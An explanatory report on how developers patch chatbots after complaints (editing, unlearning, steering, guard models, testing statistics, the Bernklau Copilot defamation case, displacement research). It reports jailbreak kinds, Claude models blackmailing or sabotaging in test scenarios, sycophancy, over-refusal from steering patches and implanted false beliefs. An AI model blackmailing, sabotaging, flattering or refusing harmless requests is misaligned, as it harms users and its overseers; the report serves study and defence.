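ROME needs a subject, a relation and a new answer. noyb's complaint about a wrong date of birth fits this form, but Anna Berg's is harder to fit because the right answer is that nothing happened. Since k₀ comes from the name alone, the edit may also affect every other Anna Berg. The edit also works in only one direction, so changing the answer to "What was Anna Berg convicted of?" may have no effect on "Which architects in Bergen have fraud convictions?"

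An edit can also lead the model to invent details that fit the new fact. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. A model edited to treat Anna Berg as innocent might write that a court acquitted her, which would still falsely imply that she had been prosecuted.

Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store facts, and it edits only one fact at a time. Newer editors try to make it practical for many corrections:

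- Some restrict each update so that it has almost no effect on a protected set of keys. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) cites a recent editor of this type, BetaEdit.
- *EvoEdit* (2025) accepts corrections in ordinary sentences, which is closer to how people write complaints.
- LightEdit, from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), selects the knowledge relevant to a question and lowers the probability of the old answer, with little training.
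- RoSE, from *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), handles several facts about the same subject.

Making edits one after another is still difficult. RoSE's overall score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. A popular chatbot could get 40 valid complaints in a morning, so a developer shouldn't yet rely on weight edits as its routine response.

### Unlearning

*Unlearning* tries to make a model lose certain material without retraining it from the start. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to find weights θ that minimize

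L_forget(θ) + λL_retain(θ).

In the simplest version, L_forget is the average log-probability of the text to forget, so minimising it makes that text less likely, which is the reverse of ordinary training. L_retain is the ordinary training loss on other text, and λ sets how much weight the developer gives to preserving other behaviour.

L_forget depends on the logarithm of the text's probability, so cutting that probability from 3% to 0.3% lowers L_forget by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 0.003% to 0.0003%, although the second cut hardly helps anyone. Training can therefore continue to damage the model long after the text has become rare, unless the retain term or an early stop prevents it. A common alternative, *negative preference optimization*, has a loss that levels off. Other methods disturb the model's internal representations instead of its output probabilities. *Feature-Selective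 Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes disturbing only selected features to reduce harm to related knowledge.

The developer also has to choose which text the model should forget, and *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that this choice largely determines what the method removes. A novelist can supply the whole book, but the developer also needs a good retain set, perhaps including reviews and plot summaries, so that the model can still discuss the novel. Preparing and testing all this would probably take days or weeks. The developer can undo the change by restoring a saved copy of the old weights, but this would also remove any later patches to the weights.

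A model that no longer produces a text may still have learned from it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "unlearning" should mean making the model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. If a company trained a model on another company's mathematical solutions without permission, the model could refuse to repeat any of them and still be better at mathematics because of them. Conversely, a model retrained without a novel might still quote its famous lines because they also appear in reviews, so a model that never quotes them would not be equivalent to the retrained one.

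*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes an early approach that split the training data into parts so that a deletion required retraining on only one of them, but says that even partial retraining costs too much for today's large models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that most methods based on the kind of training described here only suppress outputs, and that true forgetting remains an open problem. Yoon and colleagues cite evidence that a little further training, or even compressing the weights, can bring suppressed knowledge back. A chatbot can also store information outside the model, such as in retrieval databases and saved conversations. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) finds that testing the model alone can't show that the information is gone from those places too.

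Whether suppressing an output is enough depends on the complaint. Yoon and colleagues accept that it often is when exposure is the only concern. It is probably enough for Anna Berg, since an invented conviction may have no source in the training data to remove. But suppression may not satisfy a data-protection regulator, and it would be poor protection against dangerous knowledge in a model that anyone can download and train further.

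### Fine-tuning on corrected answers

The developer can also train the model on the answers it should have given. For each question x and corrected answer y, training lowers −log p(y | x), as in the first stage for the prefix, but changes the model's weights instead. If y is a refusal, the model learns to refuse.

Training on one correction alone can easily affect other subjects. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the statement that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, it also changed what the model wrote about another physicist, Robert Millikan. To limit this, the developer can add a penalty for changing answers to a chosen set of other questions:

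−log p(y | x) + λ × (difference between the new and old models' answers to other questions).

For Anna Berg, those other questions should cover her namesakes, other architects, and people who have been convicted of fraud. Without that last group, the model might learn to deny convictions in general.

Trained behaviour can spread even when the developer ties it to a specific condition. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins partly because of a training reward that applied only when the model used a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI eventually removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, which addressed the cause, unlike the instruction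 in Codex.

LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter that adds a low-rank matrix to some of them. ROME also adds a low-rank matrix, but calculates it from a formula instead of training it. In a comparison by Arif and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, a LoRA adapter reduced toxicity by 73%, against 69% for the prefix. The adapter had about 200 times as many trainable numbers as the prefix and slowed the model by 24%, against 2.5% for the prefix. Training took 2.3 hours, though writing and checking good corrections would probably take longer.

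If a developer has not merged an adapter into the model's weights, it can undo the change by detaching the adapter. Otherwise, it has to go back to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter users excessively, and started to withdraw it three days later. Going back to an earlier version also discards any good changes in the update, so the developer should keep the corrections for each complaint in a separate file to reuse in the next round of training.

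### Matching the method to the complaint

A developer can keep output filters in place while preparing any of these changes. The pairings below are starting points that a developer would still have to test on its own model.

| Complaint | Quick change | More lasting change | What the developer needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented crime by a private person | An instruction added when the name comes up | Fine-tuning on corrected answers about many private people | The accusation and details that identify the person | The model confuses namesakes or denies real convictions |
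| A wrong fact with a known answer, such as a date of birth | An instruction that gives the right answer | An edit to the stored fact | The correct value and proof of it | Reversed questions still get the wrong answer |
| Long passages from a novel | An instruction not to quote the book at length | Unlearning | The full text, plus related text to preserve | The model can no longer discuss the book |
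| Dangerous instructions | Conditional steering towards refusal | Fine-tuning on refusals and harmless neighbours | The request, the answer and many variants of both | The model refuses harmless questions |
| Insults or stereotypes in many conversations | A learned prefix | Fine-tuning with an adapter | Hundreds of prompts and a safer reference model | Bland, repetitive answers |
| An odd verbal habit | An instruction to avoid it | Changes to training rewards and data | Examples that show when it occurs | The habit spreads before anyone finds the cause |

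## Testing how far a patch reaches

After patching the chatbot, the developer will likely start by asking "Who is Anna Berg?" again. A clean answer shows only that the patch works on the wording she reported. Reporters who checked Google's liver-test removals got past them just by using a common abbreviation. A useful test also includes harmful variants, which measure generalization, and benign neighbours, which measure overblocking.

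| Group | Examples for Anna Berg | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Reported request | "Who is Anna Berg?" | No false conviction |
| Harmful variants | "Has Anna Berg ever been in court?", "Ana Berg", the question in Norwegian, "Which architects in Bergen have fraud convictions?" | No false conviction |
| Benign neighbours with the same words | "Where does Anna Berg work?", "How do courts prove fraud?" | A normal answer |
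| Benign neighbours with the same structure | "Who is Anna Karlsson?", the court question about someone who really was convicted | A normal answer, including any true conviction |

The developer should also run the whole set on the unpatched chatbot. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether the patch caused a refusal or whether a variant produced the falsehood before the patch.

### PatchBench

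Canesse and colleagues built PatchBench, released in October 2026, to test activation steering in this way. They started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections, cut them by hand to 15,314, and gave those to eight open models. The classifier WildGuard flagged 6,380 of the 122,512 answers as both unsafe and responsive to the request. Another model ranked each open model's flagged answers by comparing them in pairs. The researchers then read the top 200 for each model and kept the 50 clearest failures, 400 in all. Most earlier collections contain only harmful requests, and a given model already refuses many of them, so those requests can't be used to test a patch on that model.

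For each failure, a language model generated 29 neighbours. Nineteen are harmful variants of the original request: ten paraphrases, a French and a Spanish translation, three versions with different punctuation, one with capital and small letters swapped, and three with spelling or grammar mistakes. The other ten are benign. Five keep the structure of the original request but ask for something harmless, and five use its dangerous words in a harmless question.

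The researchers score a patch twice:

correction = share of the reported request and its 19 harmful variants that the model refuses

preservation = share of the 10 benign neighbours that the model does not refuse

The tests used four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and compared unconditional steering, which acts on every prompt, with the more selective CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer. Each cell below gives correction first and preservation second, in percent.

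| Model | Unpatched | Unconditional steering | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |

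On Gemma 4B, unconditional steering raised correction from 18.2% to 87.1% but cut preservation from 98.8% to 28.4%. The test used 50 failures with ten benign neighbours each, so the patched model refused about 358 of 500 harmless prompts, up from 6. A developer that tested only harmful requests would have missed these refusals and judged the patch successful.

Most of that damage was unnecessary, since AdaSteer corrected slightly more harmful requests on the same model and kept preservation at 86.7%. On Llama 8B, though, every method that corrected more than 80% of the harmful requests also refused at least a quarter of the harmless ones. The amount of overblocking a developer has to accept therefore depends on both the method and the model.

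Canesse and colleagues also gave the patched models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic and professional subjects. CAST lowered Llama 8B's score only from 68.28% to 68.21%, although preservation fell by 26.3 points. Few exam questions look like a request for a weapon, so the exam rarely triggers the patch. By contrast, AdaSteer on Mistral 7B preserved 96.0% of the benign neighbours but lost 11.85 points on MMLU. A developer that ran only one of the two tests could therefore miss serious damage.

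The kind of overblocking also varied. AlphaSteer on Llama 8B mostly refused prompts with the same structure as a harmful one, while CAST on Gemma 4B mostly refused prompts with the same words. If the patch for Anna Berg overblocked by structure, the chatbot might refuse "Who is Anna Karlsson?" but still answer questions about how courts prove fraud.

These results may not carry over to larger models. On Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, unconditional steering preserved 94.5% of the benign neighbours but corrected only 62.5% of the harmful requests. AlphaSteer, which had the best average preservation on the small models, had the worst on this one, at 74.8%. Scores also depend on which model writes the neighbours. When GPT-4o wrote them instead of Mistral Large, CAST's preservation on Llama 8B dropped from 70.8% to 60.6%, although the methods' average ranking stayed the same.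 A difference of a few points between two patches is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

PatchBench also doesn't show what a developer can do with one complaint. The researchers fitted CAST's trigger on 1,500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts per model, and tuned the settings of all four methods on the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. A patch built from a single reported answer would probably do worse.

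Refusal is a reasonable measure for a patch against weapons instructions but a poor one for a patch about Anna Berg. A chatbot that correctly told users she has no conviction would score zero for correction because it did not refuse. Refusal rates also miss milder overblocking. *TERM* (2026) gives examples in which a model answered a harmless question but first misread a car term as something dangerous, or added an irrelevant safety warning to its answer to a question about literature. The test for Anna Berg should therefore check what each answer claims about her and whether answers to harmless questions are still useful.

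### Building a patch from a few examples

The most encouraging evidence on generalization comes from filters that detect *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into giving an answer it would normally refuse. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tests how well a developer can defend against a kind of jailbreak after seeing one successful example. It covers six kinds, including hiding the request inside another task, writing it in code, and leading up to it over several messages.

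In their approach, a language model summarizes how the jailbreak works and then writes imitations aimed at other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each kind of jailbreak. The developer builds the defence from these imitations and ordinary harmless questions. The best of five defences was a small *guard model*, fine-tuned on the imitations, that checks the user's question before it reaches the main model.

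Averaged over GPT-4o and two small open models, this guard cut the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and that of altered versions it had not trained on by 93.6%. Filters based on text patterns also did well on the original kinds, but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones than the guard did. When the guard trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of all the attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3% when it had the full set of imitations.

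Refusals of harmless questions rose only slightly. However, Peng and colleagues measured this on ordinary questions that people had asked ChatGPT, with inappropriate ones filtered out. Few of those questions resemble a jailbreak, so this test could miss overblocking in the same way MMLU did. Peng and colleagues also trained the guard on questions from the same collection, which they admit probably improved the result.

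Later work supports both the optimism and the worry. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that rejected 96.4% of attacks on average after training only on plainly worded harmful requests. It let through 98.5% of benign prompts, but wrongly refused 10.3% of prompts on a separate measure of over-refusal. Guards that nobody updates do worse. In a test reported in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), the widely used LlamaGuard caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts and far fewer of the same prompts once they were disguised.

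*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that the Chinese security company Sangfor updates in this way for paying customers. Once staff confirm a new type of failure and supply at least 30 examples, language models generate roughly 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless. When the failure concerns a new harmful topic, all the harmless samples are on that topic too. For example, the samples include both requests for help with gambling and requests for help avoiding it, so the guard can't succeed by blocking every mention of gambling.

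The method reduced both faults at once. For gambling, the updated guard caught 98.9% of harmful requests, up from 42.6%, and blocked 1.5% of harmless ones, down from 17.8%. For role-play prompts, the old guard already caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, but it did so by blocking 66.9% of the harmless ones. The updated guard blocked only 1.7% of the harmless prompts and caught no fewer of the harmful ones.

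Sangfor's researchers were testing their own product, but they also got good results on three attacks reproduced from other groups' papers. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new types of failure, and an update typically took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the samples were weak in that language. Variants in smaller languages therefore deserve extra testing, preferably by someone who speaks the language.

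The developer of Anna Berg's chatbot could borrow the idea of multiplying examples by having a language model turn her one screenshot into 1,000 questions that might bring up a criminal record and 1,000 harmless ones about her, her namesakes and fraud. This should be easier than defending against jailbreaks, since people who look her up aren't trying to get around a filter. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid patching is a poor main defence when a single harmful answer can do great damage, because developers usually can't build a patch until at least one such answer has got out.

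### Corrected facts and their consequences

Edits to a stored fact often don't carry over to other facts that depend on it. If a developer corrects someone's year of birth, the chatbot should also change its answers about the person's age and whether they were old enough to vote in a certain election. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark for these further changes and found that prominent editing methods often failed to produce them.

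Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, looked further from the edited fact. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Then they set it tasks in which the belief mattered only indirectly, such as writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Across 24 facts, they compared three methods:

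- AlphaEdit, which edits the weights, mostly failed. It often changed one consequence of the fact without changing the others.
- A persuasive system prompt did affect the indirect tasks, but the model often gave up the belief when another model argued against it.
- Fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents that treated the belief as true affected the indirect tasks and usually survived the arguments, except when the belief was absurd.

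The fine-tuning also made the model bring up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions, unless the researchers put a marker in front of each document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. A developer that trained its chatbot on thousands of documents about Anna Berg's clean record might find it mentioning her whenever someone asked about architects or fraud, which would be worse for her than the original fault. The test should therefore include questions that have nothing to do with her. The result for system prompts suggests another test, in which the user replies, "Are you sure? I read that she was convicted."

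*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that presenting a new fact through a story helped with every dataset and training method tested. But using this method for Anna Berg would require the developer to write stories about her, which she may not want.

Even direct questions can make an edit look more successful than it is. For *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong and edited the right answers into the model. The edited model answered only 38.5% of them correctly, averaged over six editing methods, whereas earlier research had reported success rates of around 96%. The questions were slightly harder than those in the older benchmarks, but most of the gap came from how researchers had scored the answers.

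In the older tests, the software fed the model the correct answer one fragment at a time and checked whether it predicted the next fragment, so an early mistake could not lead to others. The software also cut off the model's answer at the length of the correct one, which hid anything false the model would have added. In one comparison on Llama-3-8B, the editing method ROME scored 95% with this cut-off and 48% when the model could finish its answer. Some models gave the right name and then kept repeating it, and others followed it with an invented detail.

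An answer about Anna Berg might correctly state that she has no criminal record, then add that she once paid a fine for fraud. If the developer tested only the first sentence, the answer would pass. The developer has to let the chatbot write its whole answer, under the same system prompt and settings that users get, and check all of it.

### Many patches in one model

A chatbot that receives many complaints will end up with many patches, which can interfere with each other even if each one passed its own test. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate fell to about 9%. The best method, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5%. The models also kept only about 21% of their answers to unrelated questions. In a smaller experiment with 100 edits in five batches, the first batch worked well initially but quickly became less effective as later batches were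 added.

One edit can spoil another. Suppose the model represents Anna Berg by the key (1, 0) and Hanna Berg by the key (0.6, 0.8). The edited layer is a row of two weights, W, which starts at (0, 0). It multiplies W by a key to get a single number, which the developer wants to be 1 for both women.

1. The edit for Anna changes W to (1, 0), which gives 1 for Anna and 0.6 for Hanna.
2. The edit for Hanna has to add 0.4 to her result. The smallest change that does so is 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8), so W becomes (1.24, 0.32).
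3. Hanna's result is now 1, but Anna's has moved from 1 to 1.24.

Solving for both women at once gives W = (1, 0.5), which is right for both. Separate edits go wrong because the second calculation doesn't account for the first edit.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found the same difference at full scale. After two standard editors made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B one at a time, the model had lost both the edits and some of its general language ability. Joint editing still worked after 10,000 edits. Because complaints don't all arrive together, the researchers derived an update that the developer can apply after each one. It keeps a running total of all the keys edited so far and always gives the same weights as joint editing, apart from rounding errors.

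They also calculated an upper limit on the total change to the weights. This limit grows in proportion to the number of edits if the method ignores earlier ones, only logarithmically if it takes some account of them, and not at all with their update. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) credits the stability of several other methods to a shared normalization step, and finds that performance collapses without it. *HiEdit* (2026) shows examples in which both early and recent edits still work after 20,000 edits.

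This is progress, but stable edits can still fail. When Yang and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B in batches and scored its complete answers, no method got more than 30% of 1,000 edits right, even with all of them in one batch.

Other kinds of patches accumulate problems too. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), another version of Arif and colleagues' work on learned prefixes, reports that a developer can combine prefixes by placing them one after another. At 50 vectors each, 40 such prefixes would add 2,000 vectors to every prompt. With filters, the false alarms add up. Suppose each of 1,000 filters wrongly blocks one unrelated answer in 10,000, and they make their mistakes independently. Together they block

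1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

of all harmless answers, although each one would look nearly perfect by itself.

The developer should therefore keep the test set for every patch and rerun them all before releasing a new patch. Sangfor does something similar. For each update, it retrains its guard from the base model on the data kept from every earlier update, and it blocks the release if the score on any earlier problem drops by more than five points.

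### When a patch trains on its own test

Tests lose much of their value if the developer builds the patch from the same kind of questions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to achieve a goal. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model behaved well.

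Training on about 10,000 of these responses reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22% to only 15%. Responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which covered other situations.

The researchers got better results from very different training conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These improved the test score as much as a set of near-copies 28 times as large, and the resulting model also did better in the audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, misbehaviour on the test rose to 19%.

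Anthropic trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on near-copies of the test. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that training on near-copies is risky because the test no longer detects a problem that is still there.

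They still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak. Anna Berg's complaint is narrow if the developer only wants to stop false claims about her. The developer can then train on questions about her, as long as it holds out some groups of variants, such as all the Norwegian ones, for the final test. To claim that the chatbot no longer invents crimes about private people in general, it has to test with people and accusations that were not in the training data.

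### How many answers to sample

Suppose the developer patches the chatbot, then asks it 300 questions about Anna Berg and gets no false answers. If each answer has probability p of being false, the chance of getting no false answers in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the developer can be about 95% confident that the rate of false answers is no higher than 1%.

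With 10,000 questions a month, a rate of 1% would still mean 100 false answers. The unpatched chatbot gave 300, so a test with no failures can't rule out that the patch removed only two thirds of the false answers.

To find how many clean answers a stricter limit needs, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For 99% confidence, replace 0.05 with 0.01, which gives about 4.6/p.

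| Highest rate the test leaves open | False answers about Anna Berg a month | Clean answers for 95% confidence | Clean answers for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.3% | 30 | 998 | 1,533 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These numbers apply only if no false answer appears. If exactly one does, the developer needs 473 answers instead of 299 to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 1%. The developer also can't keep adjusting the patch and repeating the test until it passes. A patch with a true rate of 1% has only a 4.9% chance of passing a test of 300 answers, but if the developer tries 20 equally bad patches, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. The developer should use new questions after each adjustment and plan a larger final test.

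The choice of questions matters as much as their number. Asking "Who is Anna Berg?" 300 times measures the rate for that wording only, which accounted for 40 of the 300 false answers a month. With the randomness turned off, as in PatchBench, 300 repeats would provide little more information than one. The developer should draw questions at random from those users ask about her, if its privacy rules allow that, and run them at the normal temperature.

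Repeating a few wordings many times can be almost as misleading. If the falsehood depends mainly on the wording, ten answers to each of 30 wordings are closer to 30 observations than to 300. Even if none of the 30 wordings produces the false conviction, up to 9.5% of other wordings still could. Angell and colleagues found that rewording one question made a harmful answer roughly 200,000 times more likely, which suggests taking this risk seriously. With a fixed budget, the developer should usually try more wordings instead of repeating the same ones.

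Reading the answers at 20 seconds each also takes about 17 hours for 3,000 and 167 hours for 30,000, so a developer will probably use another model to judge them. Judges vary a lot in quality. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight ways of deciding whether a jailbreak had succeeded. One of them, from the benchmark HarmBench, found 81% of the successful attacks, but only 53% of the attacks it flagged had really succeeded. If a judge misses 19% of the false answers about Anna Berg and flags none in a test of 300, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (1%/0.81), only slightly above the 1% limit for a judge that misses nothing. People can check the false alarms by hand. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of 30,000 answers, they have 300 to read, which takes less than two hours.

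## Checking whether the harm returns or moves

A patch that passes its tests can still fail later, either because the false answer comes back (recurrence) or because the patch moves the harm elsewhere (displacement). The developer can look for recurrence by repeating the old tests on the patched chatbot. To find displacement, it has to measure harm in areas nobody complained about and compare the results with measurements from before the patch.

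### Why a blocked answer comes back

| Cause | What happens | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The patch made the false answer rarer but did not stop it | The answer appears now and then, although nothing in the system changed |
| Refreshed sources | The search index picks up a new page with the accusation, or a new copy of an excluded page | The answer cites a page that earlier answers did not |
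| Model update | The new model responds differently to the patch, or the update removed it | False answers become more common on the day of the update |
| Lost filter | Engineers release a new version without the old rule | The filter's log shows no matches from that day on |

Because a chatbot samples its answers, a patch can make a false answer rarer without eliminating it, so the answer may seem to return when it next appears. Suppose a patch lowers the rate of false answers about Anna Berg from 3% to 0.6%. If she asks the chatbot one question about herself a day, she will wait more than five months on average for the next false answer, and when it comes she will think the patch has stopped working. The developer can check by measuring the rate again. If it is still about 0.6%, the patch is working as well as it did before.

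How a model update affects a patch depends on where the patch is. Learned prefixes and steering vectors are numbers fitted to one model's internal calculations, so the developer must recompute them for a new model. Replacing a model's weights erases any edits made to them. A line in the system prompt stays in place, but the new model may follow it less reliably. Training the same model further is also risky, since research on unlearning generally finds that further training can restore suppressed knowledge.

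Filters outside the model apply to a new version or a new product only if someone connects them to it. The names that caused errors in ChatGPT in 2024 caused none in OpenAI's API, so products built on the API did not have those blocks.

### The Bernklau case

In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a journalist in Germany, looked himself up in Microsoft's Copilot to see how it would describe his articles. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that the chatbot's answer falsely stated that he had been convicted of child abuse, escaped from a psychiatric hospital and exploited grieving women. It also included his address, phone number and directions to his home. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Copilot Falsely Accuses Journalist Martin Bernklau of Crimes* dates the incident to 16 August.

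Bernklau had spent decades reporting on trials, and Copilot had attributed the defendants' crimes to him. The public prosecutor in Tübingen declined to press charges because no real person had written the accusations. The Bavarian data-protection office then contacted Microsoft, and the accusations stopped appearing. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the same accusations reappeared a few days later.

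These accounts leave out what Microsoft changed and how often anyone tested Copilot while the accusations seemed to be gone. If 3% of its answers still contained them, someone who asked 20 times would have had a 54% chance of seeing none, so the accusations may never have stopped. Microsoft may also have blocked certain wordings, or excluded pages that the search index later picked up again. A regulator would need a record of the attempts, the software version and the sources behind each answer to tell these explanations apart.

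The Decoder later asked Copilot about Bernklau and was told instead that an AI system had falsely labelled him a criminal. The Decoder attributed this change to news coverage of his case, which Copilot could now find. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), however, reports that Microsoft had built an automatic response that described the error and said he was not guilty. Both explanations may be right, but for different dates.

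The new answer is true, but it still associates Bernklau with child abuse. Someone who only wants to read his culture blog will learn of an accusation they might otherwise never have heard. If the developer of Anna Berg's chatbot can choose, an answer about her buildings would serve her better than a denial that she committed fraud.

According to Nieman Lab's article, a permanent fix would mean removing Bernklau's name as the author of his articles. That would break the presumed link between his name and the crimes, but a chatbot with no record that he wrote the articles would be wrong about his career. The link is also only assumed to have come from the training data.

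### Where people go when a website closes

The best measurements of displacement come from research on online piracy, because researchers can follow the same people before and after a site closes. In June 2011, police shut down kino.to, a German website with links to pirated films, without warning. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) uses web browsing records from throughout that year for 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and the UK. Almost nobody outside the German-speaking countries used kino.to, so the other three countries serve as a control group. The study subtracts the change in those countries from the change in Germany, a method called *difference-in-differences*, so that a Europe-wide drop in film watching over the summer would not count as an effect of the closure.

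German visits to piracy sites fell by only 4.5%. Among people who had used kino.to, which had held 79% of the market, they fell by about 27%. If nobody had switched, the fall would have been close to 79%, so roughly two thirds of their kino.to visits moved to other piracy sites. Former kino.to users did not watch more licensed films online.

The drop was largest in the first five weeks, and then piracy partly recovered. By the end of the year, two sites and a group of 17 smaller ones each had about a third of the market. One of the two leading sites had not existed before the closure.

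People who had never visited kino.to but clicked on an article about its closure also increased their visits to piracy sites, by about 35%. Most of this effect came from articles that named other sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. The group had only about 100 people, and those who click on such articles may already have been curious about piracy. Still, this is some evidence that publicity about a block can spread the blocked material, which is a reason not to announce the details of a patch.

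*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether blocking several sites at once helps. British internet providers blocked one dominant site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013, and 53 more in 2014. Everyone in the country faced the same blocks, so the researchers compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all.

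| Block | Other piracy sites | Paid legal streaming by users of the blocked sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 site, 2012 | More visits to other torrent sites | No lasting increase |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Fewer visits to file-storage sites, no fall for torrent sites | Up about 8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Fewer visits overall | Up 7% to 12% |

Danaher and colleagues think that people who lose one piracy site usually know another, but that when many sites close, finding and learning to use a new one becomes more trouble than subscribing to a legal service. The study followed people for only three months after each block, so some may have found new piracy sites later. The film industry's trade association gave unrestricted funding to the research programme behind the study, though the researchers report that nobody outside the team had any control over the research.

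The same paper distinguishes blocking access from removing the material. The films that kino.to linked to remained on other servers, so a new site only had to list the links again. Megaupload, which the US authorities closed in 2012, stored the files itself, and studies of its closure found that sales of major films rose. An output filter is more like blocking access, because the model can still produce the answer in any product that lacks the filter.

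Displacement can also make the remaining harm worse. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. r/The_Donald supported Donald Trump, and r/Incels was for men who blamed their lack of relationships on their looks and on women. The study compared more than six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. Daily posts fell by about 55% for the Trump group and 73% for the incels.

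However, the Trump group's posts became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats and leftists, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 42% right after the move. A rough calculation suggests that the total number of toxic posts about these targets still fell. The group posted 45% as much as before, so even with 1.42 times the toxic share, it would have produced about 64% as many of these posts if it had mentioned its targets at the same rate, and it mentioned them less often. For the incels, most changes in content were too small to distinguish from chance. The study covers only the new sites that the groups' leaders promoted, so it misses members who went elsewhere.

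When a platform bans a community, some members stay on the platform. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues summarize research by Eshwar Chandrasekharan and others, which found that after Reddit banned communities in 2015, users who remained on Reddit used far less hate speech, and attempts to set up replacement communities there failed. So displacement is often partial, and it depends on how many substitutes people can easily reach.

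These figures probably apply better to some complaints about AI than to others. People who want pirated films or sexualized images will look for another source. People who look up Anna Berg aren't seeking the false conviction, so in her case displacement will mostly happen by accident, when the filter makes the system write a different accusation or when someone who gets a refusal tries another chatbot.

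### Why fingerprints work for files

Some laws require hosts to keep removed material from coming back, a duty called *stay-down*. The EU's 2019 copyright directive, for example, requires large upload platforms to make best efforts to prevent new uploads of works that rightsholders have reported. Hosts usually do this with *fingerprints*, short codes that software calculates from a file.

The simplest kind, a cryptographic hash, recognizes only exact copies, because changing a single pixel changes the whole code. A *perceptual hash* tolerates small changes. One common version works like this:

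1. Shrink the image to a grid of grey squares, eight rows of nine.
2. Within each row, record whether each square is brighter than the one to its right. This gives eight answers per row, or 64 in total.
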